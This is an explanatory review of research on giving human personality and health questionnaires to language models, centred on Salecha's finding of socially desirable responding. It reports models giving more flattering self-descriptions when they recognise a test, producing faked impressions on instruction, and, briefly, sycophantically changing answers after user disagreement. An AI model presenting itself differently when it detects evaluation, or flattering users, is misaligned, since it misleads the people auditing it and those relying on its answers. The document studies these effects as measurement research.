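# Aadesh Salecha's social desirability finding and the validity of human personality tests for language models

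## What Salecha's study found and how the result can be explained

Machine psychology studies large language models with tests and experiments that psychologists designed for humans. Researchers give models such as GPT-4 decision-making tasks and personality, moral and political questionnaires. They treat the answers either as a description of the model or as a substitute for answers from people. *AI Psychometrics*, for example, reports that six English-language models had very similar profiles on a 44-item personality questionnaire.

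Researchers who give a questionnaire to a model have to decide how many questions to show the model at once. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for this task, lists three options: each question in a new conversation, all questions in one prompt, or one question after another in the same conversation. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found that models gave more flattering answers to the same questions when the prompt contained several of them.

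### How a personality questionnaire works

The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which covers negative emotion and vulnerability to stress. Psychologists intended them as neutral descriptions, but most people would rather score low on neuroticism and high on the other four.

A Big Five questionnaire consists of Likert items, which are statements that the respondent rates on a fixed scale. Salecha's team used five options from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". According to *Four Years in Review* (2020), a survey of how robotics researchers use such scales, Likert's original version also had five points, with "undecided" in the middle. Some psychologists object to a middle option because respondents can pick it to avoid the effort of deciding.

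Human respondents tend to shift their answers towards what others approve of (social desirability bias) and to agree with statements regardless of content (acquiescence). To control for acquiescence, most questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the trait score. In *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias "exceeds typical human standards"*, Dolan (2025) gives "I am the life of the party" as a normal item for extraversion and "I don't talk a lot" as a reverse-keyed one.

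Suppose an extraversion scale has four items, each answered from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Two are normal ("I start conversations", "I enjoy crowds") and two are reverse-keyed ("I keep to myself", "I avoid parties"). The researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so that a 5 counts as a 1. A respondent who answers 5 to everything then scores 5, 5, 1 and 1, which averages 3, the same as a respondent who answers 3 to everything. Only someone who answers 5 to the normal items and 1 to the reverse-keyed ones averages 5. A middle score can therefore mean a moderate trait, indifference or indiscriminate agreement.

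Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this into a formula. The answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ a general lean towards one end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a normal item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Let $R_f$ be the respondent's average raw answer to the normal items and $R_r$ the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items. Half the difference between them estimates the trait, and half their sum estimates the lean:

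$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f + R_r) - m$$

The respondent who answers 5 to everything gets a trait estimate of 3 and a lean of 2. A respondent who wants to look sociable instead agrees with "I enjoy crowds" and disagrees with "I avoid parties", which raises the trait estimate and leaves the lean at zero. Balanced keying therefore cancels acquiescence but not social desirability.

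Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across items, repetitions and wordings. Construct validity is whether a score reflects the trait it is named after, and predictive validity is whether it predicts behaviour outside the questionnaire. Reliability does not guarantee either kind of validity. For example, someone who agrees with every item on an extraversion scale without reverse-keyed items answers with perfect consistency, but the score contains no information about their extraversion. Salecha and colleagues reported high internal consistency for their models (Cronbach's alpha, the usual index, exceeded 0.8 on each trait), but this consistency does not show what the scores measure.

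### The experiment and its numbers

The team gave the models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of test items. Each prompt contained 1 to 20 questions and started a new session, so the model had no access to earlier questions or answers. The instructions resembled those for human participants, with an added request to return exactly as many numbers as there were questions. The eight models were text-davinci-002, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, PaLM 2 from Google, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta. To compare the models, the team ran 30 trials on each.

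When the number of questions per prompt rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 0.82 points on the five-point scale, or 1.20 human SD (standard deviations of scores in a human population). Neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and the other four traits rose. A person of average extraversion who moved up by 1.20 SD would score higher than about 88% of the population. This comparison illustrates the size of the shift but does not rank GPT-4 among human respondents, because the 30 trials are repeated draws from a single system.

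For the comparison across models, the team used the shift from 1 to 10 questions per prompt.

| Model | Average shift in points | Shift in human SD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The paper's abstract reports 1.20 for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but the first figure compares 1 question with 20 and the second compares 1 with 10. When the same numbers of questions are compared, the gap between the two models is small.

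Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models show more bias. This holds for models from the same developer. Llama 3 shifted far more than Llama 2, and Claude 3 Opus shifted about twice as much as the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. But the pattern doesn't hold across developers, since Haiku shifted less than the much older text-davinci-002.

Evidence on later models comes from studies with other designs. In June 2026, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reported that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness, against 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, against 3.04. Openness and agreeableness were also above the human mean, but extraversion, at 3.10, was slightly below it, so GPT-5's profile is flattering on four of the five traits. However, these scores do not show that the profile would have been less flattering if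 the model had been asked each question in isolation.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer as invented people, once honestly and once to make a really good impression. On Likert items, answers shifted in the socially desirable direction in all 45 comparisons (nine models, five traits). This shows that newer models can produce the pattern when instructed to, but GPT-4 and the other models in Salecha's study produced it without such an instruction.

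### Recognition of the test and its rivals

According to Salecha and his co-authors, the shift occurs because a model infers from several questions that it is taking a personality test, and then gives the answers that society values. They tested whether models make this inference by showing them five random items and asking where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% and GPT-3.5 45%. The researchers add that models that recognise the test more often seem to shift more. Five models is a small sample for this claim, and GPT-3.5 recognised the test less often than PaLM 2 but shifted more.

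Language models have almost certainly been trained on these tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found traces of common questionnaires and their scoring rules in 21 models, and the more advanced ones could produce a requested score with an average error of about 0.1 to 0.2 points. Johannes Eichstaedt, senior author on Salecha's study, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that models give socially desirable answers because the behaviour appears in their training data and is then strengthened by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training step that rewards answers people prefer. This is a conjecture, since Salecha's experiment did not compare models before and after that step.

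There are at least two other explanations. One is that models give neutral or uninformative answers to isolated questions, which makes the single-question condition a poor baseline. GPT-4's single-question scores all lie between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint of 3. Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item in a fresh context. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. The models differed mostly in the lean $b$, which accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models returned the same number for every item. Many of the middle scores therefore came from models that leaned towards one end of the scale on both kinds of item, like the respondent in the invented example who agrees with everything.

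On this reading, a model needs the context of a batch of questions before it can answer based on their content, and its answers then happen to be flattering. The shift would be real, but part of its size would come from initial answers that did not reflect the questions' content. This reading does not completely fit GPT-4, because its score of 3.64 is already some way from neutral.

The other rival explanation is that longer prompts change answers for reasons unrelated to evaluation. *Beyond BFI* (2025) reports that the Big Five scores of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed substantially when the only difference was the number of questions per prompt or the presence of earlier dialogue. This confirms that presentation affects scores but doesn't show why.

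The most informative control in Salecha's study tests both rival explanations. The team told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey and showed it one question. Scores moved to the desirable side by about as much as they did with five unlabelled questions. The added statement lengthens the prompt very little, so length cannot be the main cause, and isolated questions evidently do not force neutral answers. But the label identifies the kind of text the model is completing as well as signalling an evaluation. A model that simply reproduced the typical answers to published personality tests would therefore shift too, without responding to being judged.

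Recognition also does not fully explain how the shift grew with the number of questions. GPT-4 identified the survey over 90% of the time from five questions, so further questions could add little recognition. Yet its shift grew from 1.06 SD at ten questions to 1.20 at twenty. The increase is small, but something other than recognition may have contributed to it.

Reverse-keyed items help test whether the shift comes from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. When the team reverse-keyed every item in the questionnaire, GPT-4's shift fell to 0.54 SD; when every item was keyed normally, it stayed at 1.15 SD. Agreeing more with reverse-keyed items would have moved four of the five traits away from the desirable end, but the shift was still in the desirable direction, so acquiescence alone cannot explain it.

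A habit of agreeing may not even explain the halving. If it did, the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have produced a shift between 0.54 and 1.15, but the shift was about 1.2. The negations in the reversed version could also have weakened the effect, because language models handle negation unreliably. Later work gives little support to a general habit of agreement in models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found no systematic bias towards agreeing, and Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

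The remaining controls rule out simpler errors. Paraphrased items produced similar shifts, so the models were not just reciting answers tied to the published wording. Results also changed little across three ways of ordering the items and across temperatures (the setting for randomness in a model's output) from 0.0 to 1.2. None of these checks shows whether the shifts occurred because the models recognised an evaluation or for some other reason, such as prompt length. A paraphrased or reordered personality test is still recognisable as one, and twenty questions still make a longer prompt than one. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) provides more telling evidence. It reports that models answered less consistently across items for the same construct when the items gave fewer hints of what they measured. This supports the view that recognising a test influences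 answers in general, though it does not concern flattering answers in particular.

The best-supported part of the paper's explanation is that the models recognize the questionnaire. The experiment does not establish the further claim that they respond to being evaluated. To establish that, a researcher would have to hold prompt length constant and vary only whether the prompt implies judgement.

### The same pattern in health questionnaires

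In November 2026 a second study found a similar shift outside personality testing. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 four health questionnaires, covering anxiety (GAD-7), depression (PHQ-9), alcohol use (AUDIT) and general lifestyle (FANTASTIC). Each model answered as "a random member of the public", 100 times with each item in a separate call and 100 times with the whole questionnaire in one prompt.

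In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, models gave significantly more desirable answers when given the whole questionnaire, reporting fewer symptoms, less drinking or healthier habits. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, a drop of 3.4 human standard deviations, while o1's fell only from 13.5 to 11.2. Both exceptions concerned alcohol. GPT-4o's small shift toward less drinking was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, with its score rising from 2.5 to 5.2.

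These data help check the neutral-answer explanation, because the midpoint of a symptom scale describes an unwell person. Answering every depression item at the midpoint would give a total of 13.5, almost exactly what GPT-4o and o1 scored on isolated items. Part of the apparent improvement in depression scores may therefore be a move away from uninformative middle answers. The alcohol scores do not fit this explanation. On a scale that runs to 40, the two GPT-4o models scored about 3 on isolated items and the two o1 models scored about 12 to 13, so neither pair was at the midpoint.

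O'Malley says that the design cannot isolate the cause. The two conditions differ in prompt length and the tone of the items as well as in how recognisable the test is, and a full questionnaire might lead the model to answer in a more clinical register. He prefers the social desirability account mainly because of Salecha's controls, which come from a personality test and from other models. He proposes placing the items among neutral filler of matched length, or revealing and concealing the purpose of the test at a fixed length. The study also tested models from only one developer, and newer models have since replaced them.

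### The authors' cautions

Salecha and colleagues expect the effect in tests that are about as popular as the Big Five, and hence about as common in training data. They think it may be absent for constructs that are rarer in that data or carry less social approval or disapproval. The health results give this some support, since anxiety, depression and drinking all carry stigma, but the alcohol scores did not shift in every model.

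They first recommend reverse-keyed items, which reduced the shift by about half, and questionnaires that sound less like a judgement of the respondent. They consider it most effective, but also most laborious, to combine self-report with behavioural data and to repeat findings across study designs and in human samples. Eichstaedt, speaking to Stanford HAI, suggested analysing the language a model produces or using games from behavioural economics, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Behavioural tasks need to be designed as carefully as questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found that models' choices in such tasks can follow an option's label or position regardless of its content.

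## How answers change with wording, response format and assigned persona

Salecha's team mainly varied the number of questions per prompt. Scores can also change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answer options or the character that the model plays. Researchers who call a model's answers stable may mean that the answers agree across the items of one questionnaire, stay the same when someone repeats or rewords the questions, or hold through a long conversation or an assigned role. A model can do well on agreement across items and badly on the other measures.

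### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Cronbach's alpha measures agreement across items. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For a given average correlation between items, alpha rises with the length of the questionnaire. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.12 give an alpha of 0.58, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7. A hundred items with the same average correlation give 0.93. Salecha and colleagues report an alpha of just over 0.93 for all 100 of their items, so a weak average correlation between items is enough to produce their result.

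Alpha also cannot detect a change that affects all items equally. If a new wording raises every scored answer by one point, the trait score rises by one point, but the correlations between items stay the same, and so does alpha. A desirability bias that varied in strength between runs could even raise alpha, because it would move all the items of a trait together.

Alpha is calculated from correlations across respondents, so it requires a group of them. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) object to an earlier study's method of having Google's PaLM answer as many different personas and calculating alpha across them. They compare this to having one person take the test repeatedly while pretending to be different people. A high alpha would show that this person plays characters consistently, not that they have a personality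 the test can measure.

### Rewording and repeating the questions

Gupta's team gave ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, using one prompt from each of three earlier studies. One prompt listed lettered options after the statement, one listed numbered options before it, and one asked for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The prompts produced very different scores, and in a large majority of cases the differences were statistically significant for every trait. Reversing the options or the direction of the scale also changed scores, although studies of people find that this makes no difference.

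Some of these differences may come from models misreading the scale. The third prompt assigned 1 to agreement, reversing the usual order. A model that overlooked this would get a score at the wrong end of the scale, even if it interpreted every statement correctly.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, with 17 models and 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 questionnaires. Adding a space after a colon cut Falcon-7B's share of valid answers from 100% to zero. GPT-4 was much steadier, but replacing the final colon with a question mark still changed 12% of its answers. When the researchers negated a statement, most models often failed to reverse their answers. This is a problem for reverse-keyed items, which work only if the respondent understands the reversal.

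Other early results were more favourable. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological measurement in models, describes a test by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues that covered 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, answer labels and orders. Okada and colleagues cite the test as evidence of some stability under extensive resampling. This stability is compatible with the findings on prompt sensitivity. If scores vary between combinations with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of 2,500 independent combinations has a standard error of only 0.01, but a single prompt could easily produce a score half a point away from that average.

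Retests with unchanged prompts gave mixed results too. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, tested seven models twice, a short time apart. Llama 3 and GPT-4o repeated their answers more closely than GPT-4 and Gemini did, and agreement also depended on the questionnaire and the trait. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that an earlier study, which used alternate wordings of an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled the answer options, found acceptable reliability in 6 of 12 models.

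In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave 25 open models, with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In the main experiment, they asked the questions one at a time within a conversation, in 250 random orders, at temperature 0. Larger models gave steadier answers, but the standard deviation of answers to the same question stayed above 0.3 points even in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

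Tosato and colleagues regard this as substantial instability. But a model's answers to a single question have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it answers 4 in nine question orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth. Averaging eight to ten such items into a trait score would reduce the variation, unless the answers rose and fell together. The result is also compatible with Salecha's finding that question order made little difference, because Salecha's team compared average scores under three methods of ordering, and an average can stay the same while single runs vary.

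Tosato's team rewrote items that assume a human life, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", but the models' answers varied about as much as before. In a comparison that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning before answering tended to increase the variation. The researchers suggest that a model produces a different justification in each run, which leads it to a different answer. Paraphrasing the items also added variation in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. Larger models' answers vary less, but this may be partly an artefact, because their scores lie closer to the ends of the scale and have less room to vary.

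Repeating a test unchanged is an easier check of stability than rewording it. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports 20 repeated Big Five tests of GPT-5, with standard deviations from 0.16 points for conscientiousness to 0.37 for extraversion. Adjusting the reasoning effort changed the spread but hardly affected the averages. *PTCBENCH* (2026) likewise found that scores varied very little over five trials under neutral conditions, but they shifted when the researchers placed the model in a particular location or life event. The shifts were largest in AutoGen, a framework for running models as agents, where conscientiousness scores fell several times as far as in CAMEL, a similar framework. Consistent scores over repeated runs of one prompt are therefore weak evidence that the scores would hold in a different setting.

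### Long conversations and assigned personas

Earlier questions and answers in a conversation can make later answers more consistent. In *CAPE* (2025), Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found this in experiments on seven models. Tosato's team found it only in models with at least 50 billion parameters, of which they tested four. In the 19 smaller models, conversation history greatly increased variation.

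Sandhan's team attributes this kind of consistency to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given. This makes the consistency hard to interpret, because a model can repeat an earlier claim to be sociable without having any lasting trait. The same context also makes the questionnaire easier to recognise, so it could make answers both steadier and more flattering.

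A model given a persona also has to keep up the character as the conversation moves on. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured this by having models play fictional characters and real people, talk about different topics and then complete a values questionnaire. If a model plays its characters consistently, the character who values tradition most after one conversation should still do so after another. All the models kept this ranking less well than humans do. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families did better than Llama 2 and Phi.

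Later work finds much more stability between separate conversations. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play patients and complete a questionnaire on eating-disorder symptoms 50 times. For five of the models, scores typically varied by only 2–4% of their average, and all 50 answers were identical in 30% of the combinations of item and condition. But the scores were repeatedly higher than those published for the cases the models were playing.

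Symptom scores also rose within a conversation in four of the five models tested, after nine exchanges on neutral subjects. Higher scores mean worse symptoms, so social desirability cannot explain the rise.

Repeating a questionnaire also may not show that a model's persona has faded during a conversation. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared models' self-reports of their personas with observers' ratings of how strongly those personas showed in the conversation. Between turn 6 and turn 18, self-reports for high-intensity personas rose by 0.20 points on average, while observer ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the persona prompt. For moderate personas, self-reports did not change on average, while observer ratings fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. Low-intensity personas hardly changed, but their ratings started near zero and had little room to fall.

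Models also have difficulty playing moderate characters. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which simulated students with different levels of ADHD symptoms, found that models did not portray intermediate levels consistently. Given the same moderate persona in a workday scenario, DeepSeek models expressed the symptoms more strongly than other models did, and Claude expressed them less strongly.

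### Choices between equally desirable statements

Forced-choice questionnaires, in which the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one, might be harder to influence than ratings. Okada and colleagues cite earlier work that found this format less sensitive to temperature than Likert items. Their study tested whether it also limits socially desirable answers.

The researchers first created 50 personas with known Big Five scores so that they could check whether a questionnaire recovered those scores. They drew the scores at random, with the traits correlated as they are in people, and turned each set into a written description. Words such as "extremely" or "a bit" indicated how strongly the persona had each trait.

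To build the pairs, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 personality statements from 1 to 9. They dropped two statements about voting, and an algorithm selected 30 pairs from the remaining 98 so that the two statements in each pair measured different traits but had nearly equal ratings. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points. One example pairs "Respect others", an agreeableness item, with "Remain calm under pressure", a reverse-keyed neuroticism item, both rated 9.00. The respondent indicates on a seven-point scale which statement is more accurate and by how much.

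Adding up raw points from such choices would cause a problem. Each pair has a fixed number of points to distribute, so a respondent who gains on one trait must lose on another, and nobody can score high on all five. Okada's team therefore used a statistical model that estimates trait levels from the pattern of comparisons. In simplified notation, the preference for the right-hand statement depends on

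$$\eta = \frac{a_R\theta_R - a_L\theta_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $\theta_R$ and $\theta_L$ are the respondent's levels on the traits that the right and left statements measure. The weights $a_R$ and $a_L$ reflect how strongly each statement indicates its trait, with a negative sign for reverse-keyed items. If a wish to impress adds the same amount to the appeal of both statements, that amount cancels in the subtraction. The respondent's actual traits still affect the choice.

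The nine models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 generations, played every persona under the honest and the good-impression instructions. Each time, they rated 60 statements one at a time and also answered the same statements as 30 matched pairs. All 45 shifts were statistically significant on the ratings, compared with 4 of 45 on the pairs. Some models still shifted noticeably on the pairs, so the paired format reduces faking but does not eliminate it.

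Forced choice generally recovered the persona less accurately than ratings did, although most correlations between estimated and target scores stayed at 0.50 or above. Part of the difference may be because the forced-choice version collects 30 answers and the ratings version collects 60. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings when the aim is to recover a persona under honest conditions, and forced choice between matched pairs when the respondent has a reason to look good.

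The matching also depends on who judges desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the ratings and were also among the models tested. Their ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings of 100 trait adjectives, so a serious mismatch with human judgement is unlikely in English. Okada's team recommends collecting new ratings for other languages and cultures.

Okada's study tested instructed faking, whereas Salecha's included no instruction to make a good impression. Okada's model saw a recognisable personality questionnaire under both instructions, so any self-flattery caused by recognition alone would appear in both sets of answers and largely cancel when the researchers subtracted one from the other. The effect sizes are not comparable either, because Salecha's team divided the shift by the standard deviation of scores among people, while Okada's team divided it by the standard deviation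 of the shifts among personas. To find out whether matched pairs remove the uninstructed shift, a researcher would have to present the pairs both one at a time and in batches, with no instruction to make a good impression.

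## Whether questionnaire scores measure traits and predict behaviour

A questionnaire could give the same score under every wording and format and still measure the wrong thing. *AI Psychometrics*, the study of six English-language models, argues that each model acquires a psychological profile during training because it learns from text full of human values, attitudes and personality traits. The researchers expect questionnaires to reveal this profile, which may also show in the model's output when people use it. They use psychological terms metaphorically and accept that models may only mimic these characteristics.

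The argument has three premises:

1. A model's answers reflect a stable disposition.
2. The disposition is the trait that the test names.
3. The disposition also shows in what the model does outside the test.

Salecha's result mainly weakens the claim that the disposition a questionnaire measures is the trait it names. When GPT-4 received more questions at once, its scores on all five traits moved in the socially desirable direction. A single tendency to give desirable answers explains this more simply than five separate changes in personality. The result does less to weaken the claim that models have a stable disposition, because the shift appeared across models and wordings. The experiment used only questionnaires, so it did not directly test whether scores predict behaviour elsewhere.

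### Bias without a true score

Calling the shift a bias assumes that the answers deviate from some standard. Psychologists can compare a person's self-description with ratings from friends or records of the person's behaviour, but Salecha's team could compare a model's answers only with its answers to shorter prompts.

Suppose a model's average score on trait $t$, with $n$ questions in the prompt, is

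$$x_t(n) = \theta_t + d_t\,g(n)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the trait level, $g(n)$ is the strength of self-presentation, and $d_t$ is −1 for neuroticism and +1 for the other traits. GPT-4's neuroticism score was 2.87 with one question and 2.02 with twenty, so $g$ rose by 0.85. But the data don't show where $g$ is zero. GPT-4's level could be 2.87, in which case the longer prompts made its answers too flattering. It could also be 2.02, in which case isolated questions pulled its answers up towards the midpoint. The experiment measures a change in self-presentation without revealing the trait.

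There may also be no single $\theta_t$. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, defines a true score as the average a respondent would get over endless repetitions of a test under the same conditions. By this definition, GPT-4 has one true score when it answers questions singly and another when it answers them in batches of twenty, and there is no more reason to treat one as its neuroticism than the other. "Bias" then means only that scores differ between the two conditions in a direction people approve of.

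One reply is that presenting oneself well is itself a disposition. If a model reliably gives approved answers whenever it recognises an assessment, anyone who audits models with recognisable tests needs to know that. But if this disposition explains the scores, an extraversion scale isn't measuring extraversion. The tendency should also carry over from one test to another, which O'Malley's alcohol results support less well than his depression results.

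### One component behind 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for such a general tendency on a much larger scale. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion regulation, thinking style, values, relationships and well-being. Each request contained one item, below a statement that the model was completing a psychometric questionnaire. This resembles Salecha's control in which GPT-4 saw a single labelled question, so the models could treat each item as part of a test.

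The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one standardised score per model, weighting the items by how strongly the models' answers varied together. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of these scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Each standardised score has a variance of one, so the first component accounts for as much variance as 21 unrelated questionnaires would. These percentages describe variance in the summary scores, not in the individual answers or the conventional trait scores.

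To find out what the component reflects, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Models that scored higher on the component tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. In a regression on all six ratings, the coefficient for desirability (−0.41) was larger in magnitude than the one for inner experience (0.23). GPT-5.4-Pro scored lowest, towards the end where models give socially approved answers and disclaim inner experience, and the small model Command-R7B scored highest. Scores could differ widely between models from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.54).

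Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human. They built a score from the items on which this instruction reduced disagreement between models, including items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The score correlated at 0.86 with the component, which they take as further evidence that the component concerns claims of experience. But both measures come from the same answers. The new score also averages answers with positive weights only, so it would reflect the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale that Meyer and colleagues found.

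That tendency cannot fully account for the component, because models higher on the component agreed less with some items, including ones about impulsivity and loneliness. The six rated properties explain only 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component. The component is good evidence that scores with different names share a source, but researchers have identified only part of that source.

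Plisiecki's team suggests that it comes from training after pretraining, in which developers may teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) offers some support, comparing six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, with no reliable difference on extraversion or conscientiousness. This fits Eichstaedt's conjecture that later training strengthens desirable answers, though the comparison doesn't separate human feedback from other kinds of tuning.

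The effect of tuning may depend on whether the model can tell what a question measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* examined how much of the variation in four pairs of base and tuned models' answers to a values questionnaire depended on the value each item was meant to measure. Tuning raised this share from 42% to 61%. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the intended value less obvious, the share stayed at about 45%. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the Big Five questionnaire showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

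### Whether the items group as they do in people

People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing. Factor analysis uses such correlations to sort items into groups, called factors, and a trait score is meaningful only if its items belong to the same group. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* describes two studies, by Sühr and colleagues and by Peereboom and colleagues, that used factor analysis on language models' answers. In both, the factors were arbitrary and did not match those in human data. A researcher who averages the extraversion items for a model may therefore be averaging largely unrelated answers.

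Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in work first released in 2023 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In the 2023 version, they found high reliability and validity for a personality test in 8 of 18 models. Factor analysis and related methods need respondents who differ from one another, and the team created them by adding persona descriptions to the prompt. The result may therefore depend on the personas they chose. It supports the claim that some models can answer coherently as many different characters, which matters for research that uses personas. But Gupta's objection to calculating alpha across personas applies here too.

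Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also report favourable results in another paper called *AI Psychometrics*. They used the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 each answered 13 items about Amazon's product recommendations 500 times, and 248 people answered the same items. Answers to items on the same concept generally correlated, though less so for Llama 2, and the concepts stayed distinct from one another. Usefulness and ease of use explained 44% of the variance in purchase intention for GPT-4o, 37% for Llama 3 and less than 20% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with 60% for people.

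The paper calls this predictive validity, but purchase intention is another set of questionnaire answers. Each run began with a random answer to a random question, and the model answered the remaining items with its earlier answers in view. A run that happened to open with strong praise could therefore stay positive without any attitude behind it. Ease of use mattered more than usefulness for people, with coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22, whereas usefulness mattered more in all four models. The researchers count the models as matching people because all the coefficients were positive and significant.

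### Sexist language, housing advice and replies to users

Scales for sexism, racism and morality can look valid for language models but fail to predict their behaviour well. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* tested 17 models on three such scales. Scores correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts, for example at 0.47 between sexism and racism. The researchers also had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Correlations between test scores and these behaviours were weakly positive or negative.

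Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but its letters described women with many words about warmth and care, a stereotyped pattern that can affect hiring. In the housing task, larger models within a family tended to favour white users more, although they scored lower on the racism scale. The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. This would also explain why the scales correlated, since a model trained to reject offensive statements would reject them on both tests. The study used only one task for each construct, and correlations across so few models are imprecise.

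*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared questionnaire results with models' responses to everyday requests. The researchers calculated the probability that each of eight open models assigned to various replies to real user queries. Earlier human ratings had linked each reply to particular values or traits. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the ranking from reply probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.26 and 0.11. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, which makes the low correlations harder to dismiss as a fault in the replies. However, the method covers only a fixed set of replies, and a model might write something different when generating its own.

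### Big Five scores and specific intentions

Han and colleagues used tasks that psychologists had already connected with personality in people. One was a card game in which the player chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. Others measured whether a model associated social groups with positive or negative words, whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. The last measures sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.

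About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so scores and behaviour were somewhat related. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction found in people, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Of the 12 models, only Qwen3-235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

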